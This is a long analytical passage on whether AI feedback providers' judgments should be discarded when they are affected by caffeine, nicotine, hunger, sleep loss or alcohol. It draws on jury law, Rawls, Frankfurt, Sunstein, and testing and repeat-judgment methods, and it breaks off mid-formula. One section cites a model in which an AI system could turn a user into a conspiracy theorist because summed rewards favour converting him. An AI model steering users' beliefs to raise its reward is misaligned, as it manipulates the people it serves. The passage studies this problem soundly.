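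The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the trial judge didn't have to hear testimony from jurors about jurors' use of alcohol and drugs. Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) generally barred jurors from testifying after a verdict about their deliberations or the effect of anything on their minds, with an exception for an "outside influence" such as a bribe or a threat. The majority held that alcohol and drugs that jurors chose to take were not an outside influence, and likened them to a virus, badly cooked food or lost sleep. The challenge to the verdict therefore failed, although the Court sent the case back to a lower court over an unrelated question about conspiracy law.

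The majority accepted that defendants have a right to a mentally competent tribunal, and it didn't decide that drunk jurors are competent. It held that other safeguards protected the right. Lawyers question potential jurors before a trial, court staff can watch them during it, and jurors can report one another before the verdict. Afterwards, people who weren't on the jury can still give evidence. The majority also found the allegations weak, because Hardy denied that the group sharing the beer had been drunk and described only one day when his own reasoning was affected.

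The main reason given for limiting investigations after a verdict was to protect the jury system. Without limits, the losing side could harass jurors in search of misconduct, jurors might speak less freely, and no verdict would be secure. In a later case, the U.S. Supreme Court traced the rule to 1785, when the English judge Lord Mansfield refused to consider a statement from two jurors that the jury had decided by a game of chance.

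Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that these safeguards had failed. Questioning jurors before a trial can't reveal what they will drink during it, and Hardy's group had deliberately used drugs where nobody would see them. The judge had told the lawyers he wasn't going to sit and watch for sleeping jurors. Grant (2023), in *Holding Juries Accountable*, considers the decision a reasonable reading of the rule's text, but remarkable given how serious the misconduct was.

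Marshall also rejected the comparison with a virus or a lack of sleep. He called distinguishing them from drugs "a matter of line-drawing" and said courts could separate intoxicants from minor complaints that don't affect a juror's competence. They probably could for cocaine and a mild cold. A juror who has been awake for 24 hours is a harder case, because the court would first have to decide how much impairment makes a person incompetent. Marshall didn't offer a test for that, and the majority's approach didn't require one.

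### What each line rests on

| Line | Measured harm | Ease of enforcement | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic caffeine limit | Poor match: useful doses were far below it | Laboratories could test for it, but urine was a poor guide to dose | Strong: the limit protected ordinary coffee drinking |
| Blood alcohol limits | Strong evidence of risk, but no natural cut-off | Strong: a quick breath test | Helps to explain why countries chose different numbers |
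| New Jersey's 24 hours awake | Good evidence of impairment | Weak: often depends on what the driver admits | Probably explains some of the leniency |
| Caffeine intoxication | Central: requires distress or impairment | Needs a clinician's judgment | Little direct role |
| Thirty minutes before a blood pressure reading | Plausible for smoking, weaker for caffeine | Easy for a clinic, which mostly relies on the patient's word | Probably explains the round number |
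| Barring jurors' testimony after a verdict | Not the basis of the rule | Avoids long investigations | Strong: dates from 1785 |

Sport is a poor model for AI feedback because athletes compete with one another and annotators usually don't. If coffee helps an annotator notice a factual mistake, that is good for the developer. The history of sport's caffeine limit still shows that a precise threshold can seem scientific even when it is based on the wrong measurement.

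Driving is a closer comparison for severe impairment, but a single lapse on the road can kill someone, whereas one bad label usually has almost no effect on a system. A developer can also discard the label later or have the person judge the pair again. Developers can therefore tolerate more mild impairment in an individual annotator. These differences don't help much when most annotators' judgments shift in the same way, a problem that drink-driving limits aren't designed to address.

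Jurors do the most similar work, since they weigh evidence and often nobody can check their answer. But their twelve opinions produce one verdict, which courts have strong reasons to treat as final, and preference labels don't need that protection. The majority's worry about harassment is more relevant, because most feedback givers are in some everyday state such as hunger or tiredness, and a developer who disliked the results could nearly always find a reason to discard some of them. A rule that the developer sets before seeing the answers would be harder to abuse.

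Blood pressure measurement has the most similar purpose, because doctors want an accurate reading from each patient and aren't trying to disqualify anyone. But doctors can check which conditions give the most useful readings by recording which patients later have strokes. AI developers have no comparable outcome to show whether a reply should be warm or blunt.

The 2017 guideline also recommends confirming a diagnosis with readings taken outside the clinic, for example from a cuff that the patient wears through an ordinary day of work, coffee and meals. These readings generally predict heart disease and strokes better than resting readings taken in a clinic. Similarly, if a developer wants to know what people want from a chatbot in everyday life, judgments made across their usual states may be more informative than judgments made in a single controlled state.

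## Can a principle separate tolerable states from disqualifying ones?

No single principle convincingly justifies both keeping a coffee drinker's judgments and discarding a drunk person's. A limit on impairment comes closest when answers can be right or wrong. For matters of taste, a better test is whether the person can still understand and respond to reasons, although someone over the drink-drive limit might pass it.

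### Six cases and five principles

Suppose a developer collects judgments on two pairs of chatbot replies. One pair answers a user who is panicking about a presentation, and the other answers someone who wants to quit smoking. A regular coffee drinker judges both pairs after the usual morning cup, and again on a morning without it. A smoker who would like to quit judges them five hours after a cigarette, while craving another. Of the other three raters, one has missed lunch, one has slept six hours a night for a week instead of the usual eight, and one has a blood alcohol level of 0.1%, which is over the driving limit in nearly every country.

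The developer could keep a judgment only if:

- the person has no drug in their body;
- the person's state is normal, either for them or for the population;
- the person's impairment is below a fixed level;
- the person would endorse the judgment in another state; or
- the person can understand and respond to reasons.

| | No drug | Normal state | Limited impairment | Endorsed in another state | Responds to reasons |
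|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinker after coffee | Discard | Keep | Keep | Usually keep | Keep |
| Same person without coffee | Discard while traces remain | Discard | Keep | Depends on which state decides | Keep |
| Craving smoker | Discard while traces remain | Keep by own norm, discard by the population's | Keep | Discard on quitting, keep on the presentation | Keep |
| Missed lunch | Keep | Keep | Keep | Usually keep | Keep |
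| Week of six-hour nights | Keep | Discard by own norm, keep by the population's | Borderline | Unclear | Usually keep |
| Blood alcohol of 0.1% | Discard | Discard, unless it is usual for them | Discard | Usually discard | Borderline |

Most people would probably want to keep the first five and discard the last. None of the principles gives exactly that result.

### No drug in the body

A rule based on drug use is appealing because nobody has to decide whose opinions are sound. The developer can announce it in advance, apply it to everyone and check compliance with a laboratory test. It also fits a common intuition that a drug comes from outside the body, so a judgment made under its influence is partly caused by the drug, while hunger and tiredness are part of having a body.

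The body's own chemicals, such as the adenosine that makes tired people sleepy, can affect judgment as much as a drug can. A developer who excluded anyone on a drug would keep a tired person's labels but discard those the same person gave after drinking coffee to wake up. The developer would also discard labels from people who take antidepressants or strong painkillers, many of whom would judge worse without their medicine.

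A defender could narrow the rule to drugs that people take for pleasure. The motive seems irrelevant, since someone who drinks to dull a toothache gets as drunk as someone who drinks for pleasure. Narrowing the rule to drugs that impair judgment is more sensible, but then the reason for excluding people is impairment, which lost sleep can also cause.

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) argued that the qualifications of a competent moral judge should be things that experience shows help people come to know something, such as intelligence and an open mind. He contrasted these with ideologies that reserve the truth for one race or class. His test is also useful for exclusion rules. Having no drug in the blood is at most a rough sign of a qualification in Rawls's sense, and for caffeine it is an unreliable one.

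### A state that is normal

People will mostly use an AI system in ordinary life, which includes coffee, late nights and missed meals. The choices a daily coffee drinker makes on caffeine are therefore good evidence of what they will want from a chatbot. This principle also removes the need for an undistorted baseline, because it uses a person's usual state as the baseline.

The answer depends on whether the developer compares a person's state with what is normal for that person or for the population. A smoker craves a cigarette several times a day, so craving is normal for them but not for most adults. A blood alcohol level of 0.1% is abnormal for the population but might be normal for someone who drinks heavily every evening.

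A more serious difficulty is that a common state can still impair judgment. If everyone in a town got drunk at lunch, the principle would require the developer to keep their afternoon judgments and discard those of a sober visitor. Sleep loss raises a similar problem, because people get used to short nights while their attention keeps getting worse. After several months of short nights, the impairment would be normal but still harmful.

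A defender can reply that "normal" should mean healthy, just as a doctor calls high blood pressure abnormal however many people have it. That definition handles the cases of the heavy drinker and the town. But doctors have no standard for whether it is healthy to prefer blunt replies, so the developer would need another principle for questions of taste.

Normality works better as a presumption. If a state is part of ordinary life, the developer keeps judgments made in it until someone produces evidence that those judgments are worse. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude coffee drinkers, which seems right when most of the population drinks coffee.

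### Impairment below a fixed level

A limit on impairment is based on the errors people make, whatever the cause. Two people who miss the same number of mistakes are treated the same, even if one has been drinking and the other has been up with a baby. The limit also explains why people would treat coffee and alcohol differently although both are drugs.

Suppose the developer sets the limit at the impairment typical of a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. The coffee drinker who has gone without coffee reacts a few hundredths of a second more slowly than usual, and the smoker and the hungry person probably lose little or nothing, so all three pass. The person with a blood alcohol level of 0.1% fails. The tired person, after seven nights of six hours' sleep, could be on either side of the limit. By the calculation used for Van Dongen's experiment, those nights add up to about 15 hours of excess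 wakefulness, well over half of what a sleepless night adds, but people differ greatly in how they cope with lost sleep.

The developer also has to decide whether to compare people with one another or with themselves. Suppose one person reacts in 350 ms when sober and 430 ms when drunk, while another always takes 470 ms because of age or a disability. With a limit of 450 ms for everyone, the first person passes even when drunk, while the second never passes. If the limit is 60 ms slower than each person's own best, the first person fails when drunk and the second passes. But then the developer needs to know each person's best state, which raises the baseline problem again for a daily coffee drinker.

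One good answer is to test people on the task itself and hold everyone to the same standard. If the job is to find factual mistakes, the developer can include known mistakes and see who finds them. The developer would then keep an expert who finds them all after two glasses of wine and exclude a sober person who misses half. This is fair if the test measures what the job requires.

This works well for questions with right answers but badly for the panicking user, because nobody can plant a known mistake in a choice between warmth and bluntness. The gambling experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues also suggests that a person could pass an attention test even though their preferences have shifted.

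### Endorsement from another state

The developer could ask people which of their own judgments they accept, instead of judging their taste. The person who chose the warm reply after four drinks could review that choice the next morning, and the developer would keep it if they stood by it and discard it if they were embarrassed by it. This respects the person's authority over their own preferences.

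Rawls required something similar of a "considered judgment", the kind of moral judgment he thought a theory should try to explain. The judge must have looked carefully at the facts, feel sure of the answer and have nothing to gain from it. The judgment must also be stable. If competent judges decide similar cases one way today and another way tomorrow, Rawls would count neither decision.

The craving smoker is the best case for this principle. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguished wanting to do something from wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act, which he called a second-order volition. He illustrated it with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain, but takes the drug anyway. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have the same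 conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

The smoker who wants to quit resembles the unwilling addict. If craving leads them to prefer the reply that says to cut down from next week over the one that says to throw the packet away now, the developer has a reason to discount that label, because the smoker wants to quit. That reason does not apply to their choice between the warm and blunt replies about the presentation.

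Two other smokers with the same craving could give the same label and deserve different treatment. One is happy to be a smoker, like the "willing addict" whom Frankfurt also described, and does not object to being moved by the craving. The other has never thought about it and so has no higher-order view for the developer to consult. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that both the willing and the unwilling addict lack control over their actions, but only the willing one's actions express the person's self. A test of impairment would treat these two addicts alike despite that difference.

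Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone a person and what free will is, so applying the idea to feedback takes an extra step. The smoker is judging advice, not lighting a cigarette, and may prefer the slower plan because throwing the packet away has failed five times. From the wish to quit, the developer can learn which desire the smoker sides with, but not which advice will work.

One question in Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt's paper is why we should stop at second-order desires. A smoker may want to quit but also wish they could stop feeling guilty and enjoy their cigarettes. One answer is that the series ends when a person commits to one of their desires. That is plausible for someone who has thought hard about quitting, but few people have made a commitment about whether chatbots should be warm. Another question in the notes is whether a second-order desire is always what someone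 really wants. A person who grew up believing that comfort is weakness might wish they didn't like warm replies, and it isn't obvious that the developer should side with that wish.

### Before the change or after it

The developer must also decide when to ask. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, discusses this problem for "nudges", which steer people through how options are presented without restricting their choices. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that nudges should make people better off in their own judgment. But a nudge can change what people like, so they may judge it differently afterwards than they did before.

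Some of Sunstein's examples are easy. Ted, for example, smokes and wishes he could stop. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him, he quits, and he is glad. He favors quitting both before and after, so it doesn't matter whether his earlier or later opinion has authority.

Mary's case is harder. Her insurer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that too. Either way, her opinion results from the insurer's choice. Sunstein accepts that her own judgment can't be used to pick between the plans, though it can be used to rule out plans she would dislike. Whoever chooses has to look directly at what is good for her, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

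The smoker who wants to quit may be like Ted, but the coffee drinker could easily be like Mary. The coffee drinker might prefer the warm reply after coffee and the blunt one without it, and see nothing wrong with either choice at the time.

How often the principle works depends on how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 workers on Mechanical Turk whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% agreed, though only 15% agreed strongly. The question began with a statement that many people have such issues, which may have encouraged them to agree. Even so, many people seem to distrust some of their own desires, though probably far fewer distrust their taste in chatbot replies.

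### When each state endorses itself

Sometimes a person in either state rejects the judgments they make in the other. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple mathematical model of this, in which an AI system can show a person called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The table gives Bob's score for each action before and after he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

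| | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before | −100 | 10 |
| Bob after | 100 | −100 |

Before Bob becomes a believer, he wants the system never to show him such material, even if he later comes to believe. Once he believes, he wants to see it always, even if he later stops believing, so at each stage he endorses his current preference and rejects the other.

Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired, scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants it to nudge her, even when she is tired and won't like it. They give Diana the same scores as Bob. Most people would favor the preferences Bob had before his change and the ones Diana has after hers. A formula that uses only the scores and how one state leads to the other will treat the two cases alike,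 so it can't give both answers.

Something outside the scores must separate them, for instance that the conspiracy theories are false or that exercise is good for Diana, so someone again has to supply a normative assumption. Endorsement therefore can't settle the coffee drinker's case if, with or without coffee, they reject the judgments they made in the other state.

Breaking the tie by how long a person spends in each state isn't neutral. Suppose the system adds up the score Bob gives in each round. Over two rounds, leaving him alone totals 20 and showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three rounds, the totals are 30 and 100, so converting him scores higher. A developer who sided with a coffee drinker's caffeinated judgments only because the person spends more hours caffeinated would be reasoning similarly.

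Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, including their first preferences, their last ones and those they would have had without the AI system. They found that each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as if it had done nothing, which rules out any action for Bob and Diana.

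Applied to feedback, that kind of caution would mean keeping a label only if the person gives it in both states. This would waste many labels, because people change some answers even when their state stays the same. Suppose a person judges the same 100 pairs twice and changes 12 answers when rested both times, but 13 when rested once and tired once. Discarding all 13 would remove about one change caused by tiredness and 12 that would have happened anyway.

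A defender of endorsement could say that hunger and tiredness aren't like Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues think passing bodily states generally shouldn't count as changes in what a person fundamentally prefers. Someone who turns down a second breakfast, for example, hasn't stopped liking breakfast. But the researchers add that separating such states from preferences takes value judgments, and that current methods of learning from people mix the two. The defender also ends up relying on normality, because treating the passing state as suspect means trusting the person's usual state.

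Endorsement is most convincing when a person favors the same state's judgment in both states. Someone who gives a friend their car keys before drinking alcohol, and is still willing to let the friend keep them after four drinks, has decided which of their judgments to trust. People rarely make such arrangements before drinking coffee.

### Is there a steady chooser underneath?

All this assumes that a right answer can be found once the distortion is gone. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) challenges that assumption. It criticises economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes.

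One of their examples is a field experiment on hunger that Read and van Leeuwen reported in 1998. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. This held whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Being hungry now is a poor reason for wanting a Mars bar next week, so the pattern looks irrational, but it doesn't show which choice was wrong. Hunger may exaggerate the appeal of the Mars bar, or a full stomach may make people underestimate it.

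The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a kind of exclusion line when they suggested deleting "suspect" choices, meaning those made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their plans. Infante and colleagues point out that this method ranks two options only if the person's remaining choices between them are consistent.

They argue that such methods model a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no good evidence that such an agent exists. They imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If the reasons for cake and fruit don't settle the choice, SuperReasoner may also feel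 drawn to whichever is in front, and taking it would not be a mistake. Removing every error from Joe's thinking therefore might not reveal one stable preference.

The coffee drinker could be in the same position. If they fully understand both replies and prefer the warm one after coffee and the blunt one without it, there may be no further fact about which one they really prefer.

Sunstein replies that people often do have a settled preference, but bias, forgetfulness or missing information stops them from acting on it. A man with heart disease who keeps forgetting his tablets is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are like this. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake. So their argument doesn't make every state as good as every other. A drunk person who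 prefers a reply because they misread the dose of a medicine in it is wrong by any reasonable standard. Their argument is strongest for choices like cake or fruit, and the choice between a warm and a blunt reply is probably one of these.

Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. Suppose an economist's model of unemployment gives every job seeker one home. Some real people have two homes and some have none, so the economist has to classify them somewhat arbitrarily. That is acceptable if nobody claims to have discovered where those people truly live. Similarly, a developer who needs one set of answers could use those that people give after lunch, without claiming that the answers they gave while hungry were mistakes. This seems the most honest defence of an exclusion line for matters of taste. However, the developer can then no longer tell people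 that their judgments were distorted, only that the system needed a convention.

### Understanding and responding to reasons

Rawls's competent judge has normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, looks for reasons on both sides and is willing to reconsider. The judge also tries to understand other people's interests and to notice and allow for personal biases. Rawls thought the causes of a moral judgment, such as emotion or upbringing, were irrelevant to his method. By the same reasoning, caffeine would not disqualify a judgment just because it was one of the causes.

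A developer using this principle would ask whether the person understands both replies, can say why one is better and would reconsider if someone pointed out a mistake. A hungry person irritated by a long sympathetic opening can notice the irritation and allow for it. So can the smoker, and the coffee drinker on a morning without coffee. The tired person usually can too, unless they stop concentrating before the end of the reply.

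Many people with a blood alcohol level of 0.1% can follow two short replies and explain which they like. But they are less likely to notice that they are being rash, and they might well miss an important clause in a rental contract. Whether this principle excludes them therefore depends on the task. That seems right, although it means giving up a simple rule against drunk judgments.

A person can respond to every reason and still weigh the reasons differently depending on their state. The hungry person may agree that the warm reply is more comforting and the blunt one quicker to read, but care more about speed than they would after lunch. If most of the workforce is hungry, the reward model will learn that weighting, even though everyone understood the replies.

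A defender should concede this but deny that it disqualifies anyone. The hungry people haven't failed as judges. If their answers are unrepresentative, the developer asked at the wrong time and can correct that without declaring anyone incompetent. This reply is persuasive because it distinguishes a person who can't do the task from a sample that leans one way, which an exclusion line tends to treat as the same problem.

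In later work, Rawls said that we can set aside judgments we make hesitantly, when we are upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain. Edward (2022), in *Moral philosophy and problems of anxiety*, raises two objections to this rule. One is that people could use it to avoid inconvenient judgments. Someone might stay calm when one of their judgments conflicts with their moral theory but become anxious when a second one does. If anxious judgments don't count, they never have to deal with more than one conflict.

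This would be a serious fault in AI feedback, because a chatbot's reply can itself upset the people judging it, and the more people it upset, the more of its critics the developer would exclude. Suppose 100 people compare a cruel reply with a kind one. The cruel reply upsets 40 of them, who all prefer the kind one, and the other 60 split evenly. The cruel reply wins 30% of the judgments, but it wins 50% if the developer discards those of the people it upset.

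Edward's other objection is that some people can't reach a calm state and have nobody they trust to judge for them, yet they still have to make moral decisions. Everyday states can also be unavoidable. A regular coffee drinker is affected by either caffeine or withdrawal all day, and the parent of a newborn may not feel rested for months. A developer who accepted feedback only under ideal conditions would exclude them both.

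A developer can partly solve this by choosing the disqualifying states before seeing any judgments, which prevents picking states to suit the results. Rawls likewise defined competence without reference to what a judge decides, to avoid arguing in a circle. But choosing in advance would not stop the exclusion of the 40 people whom the cruel reply upset. For them, the developer has to ask whether the feeling is a response to the reply. Being upset by cruelty is a way of responding to a reason, unlike being upset about a parking fine. The developer can answer the second objection by requiring enough understanding for the task rather than ideal conditions. "Enough" is vague, and some people think that vagueness makes any line indefensible.

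### One more sip

Suppose each sip of wine raises a person's blood alcohol level by 0.001 percentage points. An argument against any exclusion line then goes as follows:

1. A person who has had no sips isn't disqualified.
2. If a given number of sips doesn't disqualify a person, one more sip doesn't either.
3. Therefore no number of sips disqualifies anyone.

The same argument can be made about sleep. If losing no sleep doesn't disqualify anyone, and losing one more minute never makes the difference, then going a week without sleep doesn't disqualify anyone either. This is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap.

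The argument must be wrong, because the same reasoning in reverse leads to the opposite conclusion. Someone who has had 300 sips and can't read is disqualified. If a given number of sips disqualifies a person, one fewer doesn't make them fit to judge. Repeating that step disqualifies even a person who has drunk nothing. Since the two arguments have the same form, neither can be trusted.

The second premise is the one to reject. A single sip can have an effect that is too small to notice but not zero, which is why the premise sounds true. If each lost minute of sleep raises the chance of a mistake by 0.01 percentage points, nobody would notice the effect of one minute, but eight lost hours would raise the chance by 480 × 0.01 = 4.8 points, which a developer could notice.

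Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the premise. Some think an exact sip disqualifies a person, though we can't know which. Others think the line could reasonably be drawn in many places, and that each makes some sip decisive, but no sip is decisive on all of them. A third view is that the premise is very nearly true at each step, and the small shortfalls add up. The developer doesn't have to choose, because the conclusion doesn't follow on any of these views. Rawls was similarly practical. He admitted that his tests of competence were vague and would leave it unclear whether some people passed, but pointed out that others pass beyond any reasonable doubt.

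There can be good reasons for drawing a line even when nothing determines exactly where it should go. People's minds don't suddenly change on their eighteenth birthday, but there are good reasons to set a voting age somewhere in the late teens, and people need to know what it is. Legal alcohol limits for drivers are similar, and countries can reasonably choose different ones. A precise line can also be unjustified, such as a rule that only people with surnames longer than eight letters can vote.

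One test is what would happen if the line moved a long way. Moving a blood alcohol limit from 0.05% to 0.051% would hardly change anything, but moving it to 0.3% would let in people who can't follow what they are reading, and moving it to zero would exclude someone who has just had a sip of wine. These are reasons to put the line somewhere in between, even if they don't determine the exact number. For caffeine, nobody can say whether moving a limit from 100 mg to 200 mg would make the judgments better or worse. The problem with a caffeine limit is the lack of good evidence that more caffeine means worse judgments in the range that most people drink, rather than any vagueness in the limit.

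A missed lunch is more like caffeine in this respect, but lost sleep is more like alcohol, because impairment grows as the lost hours add up. The evidence supports some limit on lost sleep for work that depends on attention, though any number would be crude because people differ.

### Should the line move with the stakes?

Doctors face a related question when they decide whether a patient is competent to consent to treatment. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a sliding scale, on which the ability a patient needs rises with the harm their choice is likely to do them compared with the alternatives. A confused patient with appendicitis needs only a modest understanding to accept a safe operation that will save their life, but must show that they understand a good deal more to refuse it.

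The argument is that doctors can err by letting a patient who doesn't understand a choice come to harm, or by overruling a patient who does understand it. As the likely harm grows, the first mistake becomes worse relative to the second, so it makes sense to require a greater ability to understand the choice.

Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair find it strange that a patient could be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, when both decisions draw on the same information. They also suspect that this asymmetry lets doctors overrule patients who disagree with them. A common alternative is for doctors to check a patient's ability more carefully when the stakes are higher, without requiring more ability. Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry because they see competence as always the ability to make a particular choice, and accepting and refusing can have very different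 consequences.

The sliding scale is easier to defend in AI feedback than in medicine, although the critics make a good point about checking. Doctors who overrule a patient may treat that person against their will. A developer who discards a label does nothing comparable to the person who gave it, and the harm from a bad label falls mostly on other people. It therefore seems reasonable to keep a tipsy person's choice between two poems but discard their choice between two replies about the dose of a medicine.

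The worry about overruling disagreement still applies, but the developer can avoid the problem by setting the standard for each question before anyone answers. Suppose the developer thinks it is risky to advise a smoker to cut down gradually, and requires a good night's sleep only from people who prefer that advice. The other reply would then gain votes because its supporters faced an easier test. If everyone who compares the two replies has to meet the same standard, the developer can still take the stakes into account without favouring either reply.

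Discarding labels can make the result less accurate, so a stricter standard isn't always safer. High stakes don't make a harmless state harmful. A developer has no reason to prefer a judge who has gone without coffee just because the judge is rating a reply to someone in a crisis rather than a poem.

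## What can be done short of excluding people?

The simplest way for developers to reduce the effects of caffeine, nicotine, hunger and tiredness is probably to improve working conditions. They can also ask a sample of people the same questions in different states to measure how far each state shifts their judgments. Testing everyone's saliva or sleep would be less useful, because it would measure what people have taken or how long they slept, but not how well they are judging.

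### What the tests detect

| Method | Recent use or sleep | Amount in the body now | Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotinine test | Yes, over several days | No | No |
| Saliva test for caffeine | Yes, over several hours | Yes | No |
| Sleep tracker | Estimates hours slept | – | No |
| Self-report | Depends on memory and honesty | Roughly | Poorly |
| Short alertness test | No | No | Yes, but only of attention |

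Researchers usually classify people as smokers if they have more than a set amount of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. *Overview of Cotinine Cutoff Values for Smoking Status Classification* found saliva cut-offs from 10 to 44 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) in 11 studies. The tests correctly identified 69 to 99% of smokers and 74 to 99% of non-smokers. Cheap test strips with a cut-off of 10 ng/mL compare well with these tests. *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers* reports that the strips correctly identify 93 to 99% of smokers and 95 to 96% of non-smokers.

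Even a test that good would mislabel a fair number of people. Suppose 188 of 1,000 annotators use tobacco, as in the American survey, and the test detects 96% of users and correctly clears 95% of non-users. About 180 users and 41 non-users would test positive, so nearly one in five positive results would be wrong. People who use nicotine patches or gum to quit smoking would also test positive.

Even a correct positive result is weak evidence of how well a person is judging at that moment. Regular smokers typically have at least 100 ng/mL of cotinine in their saliva. *Tobacco and Pituri Use in Pregnancy* reports that cotinine has a half-life of 17 hours and is relatively inactive. A smoker who starts at 200 ng/mL and then stops smoking would stay above 10 ng/mL for about three days, although nearly all the nicotine would be gone within 12 hours. They would test positive just after a cigarette,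 while craving the next one, and two days into an attempt to quit.

Testing for nicotine would be more informative than testing for cotinine. In *Nicotine Dependence in a Banned Market*, a study of vapers in São Paulo, saliva nicotine depended only on how recently people had vaped, while cotinine also depended on how often they bought or refilled their devices. But a nicotine test can't show whether someone is craving more.

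Saliva tests also measure the current amount of caffeine. Volunteers in *Short-Term Influence of Caffeine and Medium-Chain Triglycerides on Ketogenesis* averaged 0.2 micrograms per millilitre before taking caffeine, 5.6 after 40 minutes and 3.1 after four hours. No known caffeine level separates good judgment from bad. In a study by Rogers and colleagues, regular consumers were already slower from withdrawal while they still had caffeine in their saliva.

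Asking people is cheaper but less accurate. *Self-reported caffeine consumption miss-matched consumption measured by plasma levels of caffeine* compared questionnaires with blood tests in two Swiss studies of about 5,700 people. Those who reported no caffeine typically had about 0.65 micrograms per millilitre in their blood, perhaps because they forgot tea or cola. Reports about nicotine can also be wrong. *Vaping cessation interventions*, a 2026 review, notes that about one in nine people who say they have quit fail a biochemical test. Annotators who could lose work by admitting to nicotine use would have a strong reason to hide it.

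Sleep trackers don't depend on memory, but they estimate sleep largely from movement and can record lying still as sleep. Even an accurate count of hours would be a rough guide, since people differ so much in how they cope with a short night.

### Testing alertness directly

Only the alertness test measures performance. The button-pressing test common in sleep research usually takes ten minutes, but researchers have developed a three-minute version for workplaces. In *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity* (2022), Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues gave both versions to 83 adults every two hours while they were awake during a 13-day laboratory stay, which included five nights with four hours in bed and 36 hours awake without a break.

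Scores on the two tests were only loosely correlated. Antler and colleagues wanted correlations above 0.70, but 48 of the 50 they calculated for lapses in attention were lower. Weak correlations are unsurprising on rested days, when people had few lapses, but they were still only about 0.3 to 0.6 on sleep-deprived days. Earlier studies mostly judged the short test an acceptable substitute. It may therefore be good enough for comparing groups, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular annotator can work that day.

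Some employers already use the psychomotor vigilance test. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, studied air ambulance crews who took the three-minute version on duty and failed if they made 12 errors (lapses or false starts). Five of the nine authors worked for the company Pulsar Informatics and the others for the ambulance operator. The threshold seems lenient, because on the day without sleep in the study by Antler and colleagues, the median three-minute test had five lapses in one group and eight in the other. Unless false starts added several more errors, over half of those tests would have counted as passes.

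A poor score doesn't show what caused it either. *Measuring Situational Cognitive Performance in the Wild* points out that long hours and mental workload, as well as lost sleep, cause fatigue at work. This is partly an advantage for developers, who can find out that someone isn't concentrating without asking about drugs or health. But a tired person may react quickly and still have different tastes than when rested.

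### Asking the same person again

To find out whether hunger shifts people's judgments, a developer can ask them about the same pairs twice:

1. Choose some pairs at random that people judged after lunch.
2. A few days later, show each person the same pairs without their earlier answers. Randomly ask for half of these judgments after lunch and half just before it.
3. Count how many answers change in each direction.
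4. Compare the net change in the two halves.

Suppose 2,000 repeated judgments of a warm and a blunt reply give these results:

| | Asked again after lunch | Asked again before lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated judgments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changed from warm to blunt | 70 | 100 |
| Changed from blunt to warm | 70 | 60 |
| Total changed | 14% | 16% |
| Net change toward blunt | 0 points | 4 points |

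The changes after lunch cancel out, so they look like noise. Before lunch, 40 more answers moved toward the blunt reply than away from it, which gives a state shift, δ, of −0.04 for the warm reply. Someone who looked only at the totals, 14% and 16%, might conclude that hunger hardly matters. With this many judgments, the shift could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 7.4 points, so the developer would need more judgments to measure it well.

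Comparing people with themselves takes fewer judgments than comparing separate groups. If a share s of answers change between the two occasions, the number of repeated judgments needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift is about

n = 7.84s / δ².

For a shift of one percentage point and s = 0.15, this gives about 11,800 pairs of judgments, or 23,500 judgments in total. Using separate groups would require about 78,000 judgments. The calculation assumes that half the people start in each state, so that any effect of answering a second time cancels out.

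Researchers already collect repeat judgments on a small scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 75 of its 1,047 judgments (about 7%) to check consistency. A developer could learn much more from the same kind of check by also varying the annotators' state. However, some people will remember their earlier answers, and a regular coffee drinker asked again without coffee may be in withdrawal. When a person's two answers differ, re-asking also can't show which one is the mistake.

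### Recording the state and correcting for it

Instead of asking everyone twice, the developer can record each person's state and estimate its effect in the reward model. Let Δr be the reward gap between the warm and blunt replies when people have eaten, and let x be 1 for a hungry person and 0 for anyone else. The probability of choosing the warm reply is then

P = σ(Δr + βx),

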